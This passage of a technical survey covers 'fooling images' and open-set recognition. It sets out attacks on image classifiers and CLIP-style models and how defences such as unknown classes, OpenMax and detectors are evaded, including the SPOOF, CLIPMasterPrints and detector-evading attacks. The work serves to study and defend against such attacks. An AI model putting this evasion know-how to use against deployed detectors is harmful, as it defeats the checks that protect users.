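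People had bred those 70 images to look like something, yet the network still called most of them "none". This suggests that the unknown class learned the style of one image generator more than the difference between meaningful and meaningless pictures, so an attacker might get past it by using a different generator. Nguyen and colleagues had two other methods, gradient ascent and directly encoded pixels, but they don't report testing either against the retrained ImageNet network.

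The paper also reports only one round of retraining on ImageNet. The fall to 11.7% is much larger than either dip on MNIST, so it is less likely to be due to chance. But one round can't show whether the protection would have lasted or grown in a second.

### Later attempts with an added class

Ding, Thakur and Li (2021), in *AdvFoolGen*, tested the extra class against a different attack. They used a generator, a network that takes a real photograph and random noise and outputs an altered picture. They trained it to produce images that stay fairly close to the photograph but push the classifier towards the two classes it rates least likely. The images keep the colours and rough shapes of the original but are obviously distorted, so they fall somewhere between adversarial examples and fooling images.

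This makes the right label debatable, so Ding and colleagues compared three choices on CIFAR-10. Retraining with the original labels, or with ten new classes to match the ten old ones, gave test accuracy of only about 25% on the altered images. With a single added class, the network recognised about 95% of the altered test images, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 88.1%.

Yet between 27% and 58% of the generator's images still got past the added class, depending on the stage of training at which the generator made them. Images from different stages occupied different regions of the network's internal representation, so learning to reject one batch gave limited protection against another. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, Ding and colleagues report that almost half of the altered images still fooled the network after retraining, with a range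 of 43% to 57%.

Those figures somewhat overstate the danger. Ding and colleagues counted an image as fooling the network whenever the network assigned it to any class other than the added one. A distorted frog that the network still classified as "frog" therefore counted as a successful attack, although many people would accept that answer. Ding and colleagues also don't say how confident the network was.

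Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the 2014 work more closely in *SPOOF*. They ran both evolutionary attacks on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers. The later two were ResNet-50, a convolutional network much deeper than AlexNet, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other.

They first reproduced the old AlexNet numbers, with medians of 90.8% for CPPN images and 25.9% for directly encoded ones. Then they ran the searches longer. The direct attack had used about 8,000 tries per class, and with 50,000 its median on AlexNet rose to 99.9%. So AlexNet seemed resistant to static in 2014 largely because the search stopped early. The 11.7% for the retrained network came from a search with only about 2,000 tries per class, so a longer search might have raised that figure too.

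Gupta and colleagues also introduced a simpler attack, SPOOF. It starts with a black image and repeatedly sets one colour channel of a random pixel to a random value, keeping the change only if confidence in the target class rises. After 50,000 tries, the median confidence was at least 96% on all three networks, and fewer than 4% of the pixels had changed. ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool this way, reaching a median of 95% after 13,700 tries.

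They then added a 1,001st class to each network, trained it on 10,000 fooling images and attacked again. The table shows the median confidence before and after:

| Network | Attack | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 90.81% | 83.97% |
| AlexNet | Direct, long search | 99.91% | 99.72% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.85% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 51.62% | 60.05% |
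| ResNet-50 | Direct, long search | 79.51% | 2.60% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.02% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 79.48% | 75.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct, long search | 99.49% | 99.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.61% | 99.99% |

The extra class only slowed SPOOF down. Its numbers were slightly higher after retraining, but it also had three times as many tries, so the increase doesn't mean that retraining made the networks worse. Retraining clearly succeeded only for ResNet-50 against directly encoded images, where the median fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. SPOOF still reached 99.7% on the retrained ResNet-50, so here too the protection depended on how the attacker made the images.

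For AlexNet and CPPN images, the drop from 91% to 84% may not be a failure to reproduce the 2014 result, because the two experiments trained their networks differently. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network from start to finish with the extra class, whereas Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer and froze everything before it. Their unknown output could only combine features that the network had already learned for telling the 1,000 known classes apart. If recognising CPPN images requires new features in the earlier layers, retraining the final layer can't supply them. The 2014 ImageNet result therefore still holds for the attack it tested, and the newer numbers are mainly evidence against retraining only the final layer.

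### Models that match images to text

Many recent systems have no fixed set of classes. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. A score of 1 would be a perfect match, but even a photograph with a fitting caption usually scores only about 0.3.

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, exploited the fact that scores can go above 0.3. They searched for a single image that would match many captions at once by repeatedly adjusting the image to raise its lowest caption score. In one test the captions were the titles of ten famous paintings. Each painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title, while one unrecognisable image scored about 0.54 with all ten.

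In another test, a single image made for 25 ImageNet classes outscored 99.9% of the real photographs of those classes. A version of the attack that didn't use the model's weights reached 97.9%. Two newer models of the same general kind, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable.

Freiberger and colleagues' attempts to defend CLIP had results similar to those of the MNIST experiment. CLIP represents images and captions as numbers that fall in somewhat separate regions, and the researchers moved the two regions closer together. The existing fooling image then outscored only 3% of real photographs. But when they ran the search again on the adjusted model, the new image outscored 63%, down from 99.9% before the adjustment but still far from safe.

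They also trained a separate network to detect fooling images, which made up half of its training set. It was right on 99% of new examples, but these came from the same procedure as the training examples, so the figure is comparable to LeNet's near-perfect score on held-back fooling images. It doesn't measure how well the detector would do against someone trying to get past it.

There is less evidence about large models that can discuss pictures in words than about these classifiers. When Earle and colleagues replaced PicBreeder's visitors with such models, some of the resulting collections filled up with nondescript, noisy images that the researchers call "potentially adversarial". This is only weak evidence that the models can be fooled, because the researchers were studying creativity and weren't trying to fool them.

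### Real photographs that dissolve into noise

The most recent experiments, in Borji's *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), start instead with a real picture that the network classifies correctly and distort it beyond recognition while keeping the network's answer the same. The attack sets a minimum distance from the original, whereas a perturbation budget sets a maximum. Each step changes the pixels to lower the cross-entropy loss for the original class, then moves the image further from the original if it is still too close.

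On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 still gave the right label with about 100% confidence after the attack had turned the picture into coloured noise. The attack also worked on a small vision transformer and on a 152-layer ImageNet network. In a pilot study, five volunteers recognised 85% of the clean images and 8% of the most heavily altered ones, for which they mostly answered "cannot tell". The sample is tiny, but the gap between the volunteers' 8% and the network's confidence of about 100% is large.

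Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, made images of the same kind and concluded that they are spread widely across the space of possible images, including far from real images. An unknown class would have to cover much of that space to reject them all.

None of Borji's networks had an unknown class, but the experiment tested two scores that developers use to reject inputs without one, confidence and the overall level of the logits. Thresholds on each score caught 0% of the altered CIFAR-10 images. The logit level had helped to separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures, but nobody had optimised the house numbers to fool a network. The attack also succeeded every time against a network given adversarial training, which trains a network to resist small changes to its inputs.

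A third method measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. It looked much better at first, catching every altered picture on ResNet-18. Borji then changed the attack's search to minimise that distance as well. Detection fell to 0%, while the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time and its images were as far from the originals as before.

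## 2014 to 2019: why new fooling images escape the unknown class

A network can learn to reject almost every fooling image in its training set and still accept new ones from the same generator. Training constrains the unknown output only on the kinds of image in the training data, so an attacker can search for fooling images of other kinds.

### Training fixes only a ratio

Write p_in(x) and p_out(x) for how common an image x is among the known images and in the outlier data, and λ for the amount of outlier data divided by the amount of known data. The ideal unknown output that Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out is then

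P(unknown | x) = λ p_out(x) / (λ p_out(x) + p_in(x))

It comes straight from the training penalty. Let u be the probability that the network gives to "unknown" for the image x. The known classes share the remaining 1 − u, so the part of the average penalty that depends on u is proportional to

−p_in(x) log(1 − u) − λ p_out(x) log u

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives p_in(x) / (1 − u) = λ p_out(x) / u, and solving for u gives the formula.

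Only the ratio of the two densities matters. Take an image with p_in = 10⁻³⁰ and p_out = 10⁻⁴⁰, and let λ = 1. On this scale pure static, in which every possible image is equally common, has a density of 1. Neither the known images nor the outlier data would plausibly contain this image, but the formula gives

P(unknown | x) = 10⁻⁴⁰ / (10⁻⁴⁰ + 10⁻³⁰) ≈ 10⁻¹⁰

A perfectly trained classifier would therefore accept the image with near certainty. Ten times as much outlier data would raise the probability of "unknown" only to 10⁻⁹, and reaching 50% would take ten billion times as much. Similarly, Chow's reader accepted a measurement of 40 because it compared two tiny numbers without accounting for how small both were.

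In theory, using static as the outlier data would solve this. p_out would be 1 everywhere, the formula would become λ / (λ + p_in(x)), and the unknown probability for the same image would be almost exactly 1. Bitterwolf and colleagues favour outlier data that cover the whole space of images, because the formula is then defined for every input. But they warn that a real network may approach the ideal infinitely slowly. A network can tell photographs from static by very simple means, and the researchers see no reason to expect this to teach it much about other photographs or other kinds of nonsense.

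The ratio alone also can't explain why retraining failed on digits. The new fooling images came from the same kind of generator as the outlier data, and nobody writes digits that look like them, so an ideal classifier would have rejected them. The last retrained network did reject nearly all the held-back examples. However, the penalty is an average, so it is hardly affected by rare failures, which are what an attacker searches for. If the network gives the "unknown" class a probability of 0.001 on one outlier image in a million, that image adds only about 0.000007 to the average penalty.

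### One step away from random noise

In an appendix on "rubbish class" examples, Goodfellow and colleagues tested how classifiers handle random noise. They drew each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any known class a probability above 50%. Most of their networks used maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. Softmax regression has no hidden layers, so its logits are weighted sums of the pixels.

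| Classifier | Known classes | Noise images accepted | Average confidence when accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST digits | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with ten separate outputs | MNIST digits | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST digits | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST digits | 0% | none accepted |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

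Replacing softmax with separate outputs helped, but the network still accepted two thirds of the noise. The digit classifiers of the 1990s similarly accepted inverted patterns, though they didn't use softmax. Depth isn't the cause either, because softmax regression, which has only one layer, also accepted most of the noise.

These figures exaggerate the problem for real images. MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, but about two thirds of the values in this noise are negative or above 1, so no camera or scanner would produce such an input.

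The accepted images were also spread very unevenly across the classes. The MNIST network labelled 45.3% of them as fives and none as eights, and the CIFAR-10 network labelled about half as frogs and none as airplanes. To reach a chosen class, Goodfellow and colleagues took a noise image and moved it one step along the gradient of that class's probability. On CIFAR-10, a single step succeeded every time for frogs and trucks, 24.7% of the time for airplanes, and 75.3% on average. Goodfellow and colleagues considered the long evolutionary searches of Nguyen and colleagues unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, because an attacker who fails can draw new noise and try again.

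As a defence, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on random noise, without losing accuracy on ordinary images. A noise image changed by a single gradient step still fooled it. They give no success rate for that step and don't mention an extra output for an unknown class, so the experiment is evidence about training on noise in general.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) argues that a network responds to small changes almost as a linear function does, and that small changes add up over many pixels. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of 784 pixels and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. An attacker who changes each pixel by 0.25, always in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the logit by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. That multiplies the odds of the class by about 18,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically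 move the logit by only 0.35. Training on random noise therefore gives the network almost no examples of what an attacker can do, because a random change would have to be 28 standard deviations from the mean to raise the logit as much.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured the same gap with noise that stays within the normal pixel range. They smoothed random images, stretched their contrast and used them for half of every training batch. Their networks had no unknown class. Instead, the training target for noise was an even spread over the known classes, which means a confidence of 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. An attack then changed each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3. The table gives the average confidence:

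| Known classes | Noise, ordinary training | Noise, trained on noise | Attacked noise, ordinary training | Attacked noise, trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.3% | 10.0% | 100% | 10.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 72.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 10.0% | 100% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 61.4% | 1.0% | 100% | 98.5% |

Training on noise worked perfectly against ordinary noise. Outside MNIST, it hardly worked against noise that an attacker had modified, even though the modified images still looked like noise. MNIST is a real exception, but the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.3, and fooling images have no such limit.

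### Proof for linear classifiers

A short proof shows that no amount of outlier data can help a purely linear classifier. Let the logit of known class k be w_k·x + b_k and the logit of the unknown class be w_u·x + b_u. Each w is a list of weights, one per pixel of the image x, each b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose w_k and w_u differ, and let d = w_k − w_u.

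Start from any image x₀ and move a distance controlled by t along d, so that x = x₀ + t·d. The known class's lead over the unknown class is then

z_k − z_u = (d·x₀ + b_k − b_u) + t‖d‖²

The bracket is a fixed number and ‖d‖², the sum of the squared entries of d, is positive, so the lead grows without limit as t grows. The unknown probability is at most exp(−lead), so it approaches zero, even if another known class overtakes class k.

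For example, suppose an image has two pixels, w_k = (1, 0) and w_u = (0, 1), and the unknown class starts with a lead of 10. Here d = (1, −1) and ‖d‖² = 2, so the classes tie at t = 5. At t = 10 the known class leads by 10, which is odds of about 22,000 to 1. More outlier data would change the weights and constants, and therefore the starting lead and how fast it shrinks, but the known class would still overtake the unknown class. A constant "none" logit is the special case where w_u is zero.

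A linear classifier with an unknown class can still be fooled when pixels are limited to the range from 0 to 1. Within that range, class k's lead over the unknown class is largest for the black-and-white pattern whose pixels are 1 where d (the weights for class k minus those for the unknown class) is positive and 0 where d is negative. The pattern's lead is at least as large as that of any real image of class k, so a classifier that accepts even one such image must also accept the pattern.

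### Far from the data in deeper networks

Many modern image classifiers are linear in pieces, though not overall, because they use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the logits are weighted sums of the pixels, with weights that differ from those in neighbouring regions.

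Hein and colleagues used this to prove that ReLU networks become overconfident far from their training data. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor s traces a straight line outwards. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one it has left, and there are finitely many of them, so it must eventually stay in one. From then on the network is a linear classifier. In almost every direction, one class's logit grows faster than all the others. Its lead grows in proportion to s, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in that last region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very mild and point out that nobody knows how to make training violate it.

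They conclude that neither rescaling the logits nor adding a reject option can detect these inputs. That is true of a reject option based on confidence, but not necessarily of a trained unknown class. In the theorem, the unknown class is one more output, and it could be the one that scores highest in any given direction.

A ReLU network can represent an unknown class that wins far enough from the origin in every direction. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of a pixel, as max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ). If the known logits are weighted sums of the pixels and no weight is larger than 1 in size, none of them can grow faster than Σ|xᵢ|. An unknown logit of 2·Σ|xᵢ| − C therefore exceeds them all far enough out, and a large constant C keeps it low near the known images. Ordinary training doesn't enforce anything like this, because the outlier data contain no examples that far out, so nothing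 the network does there is penalized. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, got a related guarantee by restricting the signs of some weights.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to images, since a pixel can't be infinitely bright. Hein and colleagues checked how much this matters by multiplying random images by a growing factor until an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of these inputs were not valid images, so they clipped every value to the range from 0 to 1. For each dataset, the network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images. With a factor of 8, roughly seven pixel values in eight end up at full brightness, so an almost white picture with dark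 specks was enough to fool the CIFAR-10 network.

The theorem shows that nothing in the design of a ReLU network makes its confidence fall as inputs get farther from the training data. It doesn't explain the fooling images of 2014, because those were all valid images.

In a radial basis function network, each unit responds only near a stored centre, so far from all the centres every logit approaches zero and softmax gives the classes nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues worked out the distance required. With ten classes, a width parameter of γ = 1 and weights that differ by at most 100 in total between any two classes, every probability is within one percentage point of 10% when the input is at least 2.64 from the nearest centre. Adding a constant "none" logit slightly above zero would make rejection the most probable answer there.

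Goodfellow and colleagues tested networks that have low confidence when fooled, and found drawbacks. Their network without hidden layers misclassified 55.4% of adversarial examples based on MNIST, with an average confidence of only 1.2% on the mistakes. But its confidence on ordinary digits was just 60.6%, and its units generalise poorly because they don't tolerate significant changes to a digit. Every deep version that resisted attacks had a high error rate on its own training images. Goodfellow and colleagues suspect that the linear behaviour that makes networks easy to fool also makes them easy to train.

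### A few cues are enough

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a discriminative model, such as an ordinary classifier, only has to learn the features that separate each class from the others, because it estimates only how probable each class is for a given image. A classifier may be able to tell starfish from the other 999 ImageNet classes by orange on blue alone, without learning that a starfish has five arms.

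The training penalty encourages this. Its gradient on the correct logit has magnitude 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct class. If colour alone gives "starfish" a probability of 0.99, the gradient is only 1% of its maximum, so the network has little incentive to learn anything further. It then classifies every image with the right colours as a starfish, and photographs of starfish are only a tiny fraction of those images.

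Three observations support this account for the patterned fooling images. Separate searches for the same class produced quite different patterns, which suggests that each class has several sufficient cues. Closely related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, often shared a pattern. Many images also repeated one element, and when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, confidence often fell slightly. The extra copies had therefore often raised confidence, whereas a network that had learned how a whole remote control looks should have become less confident as rows of buttons were added.

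Different networks share some cues. AlexNet and GoogLeNet have different designs, but AlexNet matched GoogLeNet's top label on 20.7% of the images evolved to fool GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's on 17.3% of those evolved to fool AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would match only 0.1% of the time. Still, the two networks gave most of the images different top labels.

For the unknown class, too, the classifier needs to learn only the cues that separate that class's training images from the known classes. If all the outliers have smooth colour gradients and mirror symmetry, it can rely on those cues without learning to recognise the absence of a real object. An attacker then only has to make an image that includes a cue for a known class and leaves out the cues for "unknown".

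Static is harder to explain this way, because people see no starfish colours or buttons in it. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the visible structure in the 2014 images came from the search method and wasn't needed to fool the networks. The combined effect of many tiny changes explains static better.

### Would it help to model the images themselves?

Nguyen and colleagues hoped that generative models would be harder to fool. A generative model estimates p(x), which is how common an image is, as well as the class probabilities. A classifier could then discount its answer whenever p(x) is low. Such models didn't scale to ImageNet in 2014, so Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the idea.

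The proposal removes p_out from the density ratio. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that ranking images by true density gives the same order as ranking them with an ideal classifier trained against static. The hope was that a model trained to estimate density would come closer to that ideal than a classifier shown random examples of static.

In the same month, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can classify MNIST digits by itself with an error rate of 0.88%. With changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, its error rate rose to 97.5%. This shows that a generative model isn't automatically robust, but it doesn't quite test the proposal, because they counted wrong labels and didn't check whether p(x) had fallen.

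Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested p(x) directly, without any attacker. Their main model was Glow, an invertible network that computes the density exactly. They report the result in bits per dimension, the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, so a lower number means a more probable image.

| Glow trained on | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
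|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

The model rated the unfamiliar images as more probable than the familiar ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore rated the house numbers, on average, about 2³³⁰⁰ times as probable as images like those it was trained on. Two other types of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, had the same problem. Averaging five copies of Glow didn't help, and the problem was present throughout training. Images of a single uniform colour were rated the most probable of all, at 0.589 bits per value, so a rule that rejects images with low p(x) would accept a blank image more readily than any photograph.

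Nalisnick and colleagues explain that house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. A bell curve in many dimensions behaves in the same way. With 3,072 independent measurements, the density at the exact centre is about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at a typical sample, yet samples practically never fall near the centre because that region has so little volume. If this explanation is right, fading a picture towards grey should raise its p(x), and it did. The derivation uses a rough approximation and covers only a simplified version of Glow. They also note that other scores computed from generative models, and models trained with outliers, can detect unfamiliar images, so their evidence is only against thresholding p(x).

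Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, proved that even a nearly perfect generative classifier can't guarantee to detect an attack. Their proof uses two classes arranged around a ball. With illustrative numbers, class 0 lies almost entirely in a thin shell just outside the ball, with one in 1,000 of its members inside. Class 1 lies almost entirely farther out, with one in a million inside. The odds are therefore 1,000 to 1 that an input inside the ball belongs to class 0.

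The model's distribution for class 1 is exactly right, but it spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell. With 3,072 dimensions and a shell 1% as thick as the ball's radius, the ball makes up only about one part in 2 × 10¹³ of their combined volume. The model therefore puts almost no class 0 probability inside the ball and labels everything there class 1, with odds of about 20 million to 1. An attacker can move nearly any class 0 input inwards by 1% of the radius, which makes the label wrong and raises p(x), so no threshold on p(x) catches it. The model is still almost perfect by the standard measure of distance between distributions, because the ball contains so few real examples.

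Fetaya and colleagues trained Glow to classify as well as generate, and added a "non-image" answer for any input whose density fell below a threshold. They then ran an attack that starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves towards the target image, using only inputs that the model accepts. Within a small budget, it never succeeded on MNIST and always succeeded on CIFAR-10. The model assigned a much lower density to a blend of two digits than to either digit, but a higher density to a blend of two CIFAR-10 photographs than to either photograph. This appears to explain the difference, because the attack could move between photographs without falling below the threshold. A gradient attack on the same CIFAR-10 models succeeded at most 6% of the time, so testing with that attack alone would have made them look well protected.

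Fetaya and colleagues also blame the training objective. Encoding a CIFAR-10 image takes more than 10,000 bits, and knowing which of the ten classes it belongs to saves at most 3.3 of them. A model trained to assign high probability to images therefore improves almost nothing on that objective by learning to tell frogs from trucks.

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reports the best result for the generative approach. The researchers trained a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. To classify an image, the system searches for the closest match each autoencoder can generate and compares the ten scores. Ordinary softmax could still be very confident when all ten scores were tiny, so they added a constant to every term, which spreads the probability evenly across the digits in that case. Gradient ascent from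 random noise produced unrecognisable images that an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one classified with 90% confidence. It produced no such images for the new model, which classified 99.0% of ordinary digits correctly.

The constant resembles the fixed "none" logit that Matan and colleagues added in 1990. Schott and colleagues found that adding it to ordinary networks did nothing against unrecognisable images, because it works only if the scores fall as images get farther from the data. In their model the scores must fall, since each one drops with the squared distance between the image and the best match. In this respect the model is closer to a radial basis function network than to Glow, which may matter more than the fact that it is generative. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the search inside the model makes gradients hard to compute, which could have weakened the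 attacks. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, the method classified only 54% of images correctly.

### Why photographs and digits gave different results

The explanations make different predictions about the 2014 retraining, which failed on MNIST and sharply reduced confidence in new fooling images on ImageNet.

The density ratio alone implies that retraining should have worked on both MNIST and ImageNet, since the generator's patterns are neither digits nor photographs. This is consistent with the ImageNet result, but the MNIST failure would have to come from the limits of real training. The ratio also implies that the ImageNet protection would weaken against a different generator whose images fall where p_out is no longer high, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't report that test.

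If anything, linearity predicts that photographs should be harder to defend than MNIST images, which is the opposite of what happened. AlexNet received 227 × 227 colour pixels, or 154,587 values, almost 200 times as many as an MNIST image has, so many more small changes can add up. But this prediction applies to gradient ascent. A search through CPPNs can't adjust each pixel separately, so it can't exploit most of those extra values. Goodfellow and colleagues did expect their one-step attack to succeed less often with more classes, because a step might raise the score of the wrong class. That can't explain AlexNet's improvement after retraining either, because it already had 1,000 classes when it was easy to fool.

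Cues left by the generator best explain the difference. Retraining should work when the known images lack these cues and the attacker can't remove them. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' suspicion that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

The same account may explain why Hein and colleagues succeeded only on MNIST, the dataset on which Nguyen and colleagues failed. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, while smoothed noise is full of greys. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't remove all the grey, but a CPPN can draw in black and white from the start. Neither group tested this directly.

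A threshold on p(x) would probably have given the opposite results to the unknown class. It might have accepted the CPPN images that the retrained ImageNet network learned to reject, because generative models trained on photographs assign higher probability to smooth, low-contrast pictures, and many CPPN images are smooth and regular.

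## 2015 to 2020: OpenMax, null labels and the attacks on them

After the 2014 experiments, researchers tried two kinds of fix. Some stopped using outlier data and computed a score for "unknown" from the known classes alone. Others kept the extra class but trained it on adversarial examples, which lie much closer to real images than the 2014 patterns do. Both fixes worked well against attack images made without them in mind, but much worse against attacks designed to get past them.

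### Open space risk

Bendale and Boult argued that developers can always train an "other" class on known unknowns, but nobody can collect examples of every unknown object. They wanted a classifier that rejects an image because it is far from the known classes, whatever it shows.

They built on the idea of open space risk, which Scheirer and colleagues had defined as the risk of giving a known label to an input far from all the training examples. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts x and 0 where it rejects it. Let O be the open space, meaning everything far from the training examples, and let S be a large region that contains both the open space and the examples. The risk is then

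R = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

which is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. On Vasconcelos's two-cluster map this share was close to one, because the network accepted almost the whole map and the clusters covered little of it.

The definition doesn't specify what "far" means. Pixel distance is a poor choice because an adversarial example is very close to a real photograph by that measure. Bendale and Boult measured distance between logits instead. They call an image's full list of logits its activation vector, which has 1,000 entries for an ImageNet network.

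Real photographs of one class tend to produce similar activation vectors. A photo of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for "hammerhead" and for other sharks, whales and large fish, but barely changes those for birds or baseballs. The fooling images of 2014 raised the logit of one class without reproducing the rest of the pattern. Softmax confidence doesn't reflect whether the pattern is missing, because it goes up whenever the winning logit rises or the others fall.

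### How OpenMax works

OpenMax, the method Bendale and Boult proposed, replaces the softmax step of a finished network, so the network needs no retraining. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) describes it as the first deep open-set classifier that did without background samples. The developers prepare it with three steps for each known class:

1. Run the training images of the class through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
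2. Average their activation vectors. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
3. Measure how far each of these images lies from the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances.

The Weibull distribution is a standard model for extreme values. Only the largest distances matter here, because the aim is to learn how far a genuine member of the class can stray. The fitted curve turns a distance d into a probability:

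W(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

Each class has its own τ, λ and κ, which set the curve's position, scale and shape. W is near 0 for distances typical of the class's real images and approaches 1 for distances that almost none of them reach.

For a new image, OpenMax takes the ten classes with the highest logits and discounts each one according to its distance. The class ranked i-th, with logit vᵢ, keeps the fraction

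ωᵢ = 1 − ((10 − i)/10) · Wᵢ(dᵢ)

of that logit, where dᵢ is the distance from the image's activation vector to the mean for that class. The amounts removed add up to the logit of the unknown class:

v_unknown = Σᵢ (1 − ωᵢ) vᵢ

(The paper's printed algorithm has 1 − W in place of W, which would discount the most typical images, but the accompanying text describes the version given here.) OpenMax then applies ordinary softmax to all 1,001 logits. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

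Suppose an image gets logits of 10, 3 and 2 for its top three classes and 0 for the other 997. Softmax gives the top class a confidence of 0.96. If the activation vector is far from the means of all three classes, every W is 1 and the classes keep 10%, 20% and 30% of their logits, which fall to 1, 0.6 and 0.6. The unknown logit becomes 12.8, and the probability of "unknown" is 0.997. If the activation vector is close to those means, every W is about 0 and the confidence stays at 0.96.

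The method resembles the guard units of 1993, except that OpenMax compares the network's outputs with a stored average, not the images themselves.

### Results on fooling images made earlier

Bendale and Boult used 80,000 images to test OpenMax on a public copy of AlexNet. Of these, 50,000 were ImageNet photographs from the known classes and 15,000 were photographs from 360 categories that ImageNet dropped after 2010. The other 15,000 were fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues, 15 for each class.

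OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these images correctly (4.3 percentage points) than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more (12.3 points) than the unmodified network. A confidence threshold alone therefore provided about two thirds of the improvement over the unmodified network. OpenMax was particularly good at rejecting the fooling images. Fitting the Weibull curves to more than 20 distances made it reject still more of them, but also more genuine photographs.

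OpenMax uses no outlier data in training, but Bendale and Boult describe tuning its settings on training images and a sample of unfamiliar photographs. They did not use the fooling images to choose the threshold.

Bendale and Boult also acknowledged that OpenMax would fail to reject unknown things that closely resemble a known class, such as another species of shark, or an adversarial example that turns a hammerhead into a great white, because the two classes have similar activation vectors. OpenMax rejected an altered hammerhead image that AlexNet had labelled "scuba diver", but when the same image was slightly blurred, it accepted it as a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79. Bendale and Boult left adversarial examples out of the main test because the result would depend on which pairs of classes they chose.

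Nguyen and colleagues had made the fooling images before OpenMax existed, by searching for high softmax confidence. Their search did not require the logits of related classes to match those of real images. Bendale and Boult argued that an attacker would need a high score for the chosen class and plausible relative scores for the 999 others to get past OpenMax. They hoped that any image meeting both conditions would also look like the class to people.

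Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open space risk when distance is measured between activation vectors. OpenMax rejects an image if its activation vector is far enough from the relevant class means, but the proof doesn't restrict which images can have activation vectors near a mean. AlexNet turns more than 150,000 pixel values into an activation vector of 1,000 logits, so a vast number of different images can have nearly the same activation vector, and some of those images may look like static.

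### Attacking OpenMax directly

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, looked for such images. Boult was also one of the inventors of OpenMax. Their attack picks a target activation vector t and changes the pixels of an image x to reduce

½ ‖t − v(x)‖²

where v(x) is the image's activation vector. Each step moves the most affected pixel by one brightness level out of 255. The search stops as soon as the network gives the chosen label, or gives up after 500 steps.

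They tried two kinds of target. The crude one has a logit of 100 for the chosen class and −100 for every other class. The other is the mean activation vector of the chosen class, the point from which OpenMax measures distance.

The network was GoogLeNet, once with softmax and once with OpenMax. The attacks started from eight photographs, two patterned fooling images from 2014 and two images of random noise. OpenMax labelled the last four "unknown" before the attack. The researchers then tried to turn each starting image into every other known class, nearly 12,000 attempts for each combination of network and target. The table gives the share that succeeded:

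| Starting image | Softmax, crude target | OpenMax, crude target | OpenMax, mean of the class as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight photographs (average) | 99.9% | 81.2% | 99.5% |
| Patterned image 1 | 99.9% | 81.8% | 98.2% |
| Patterned image 2 | 99.6% | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| Random noise 1 | 99.9% | 79.3% | 95.6% |
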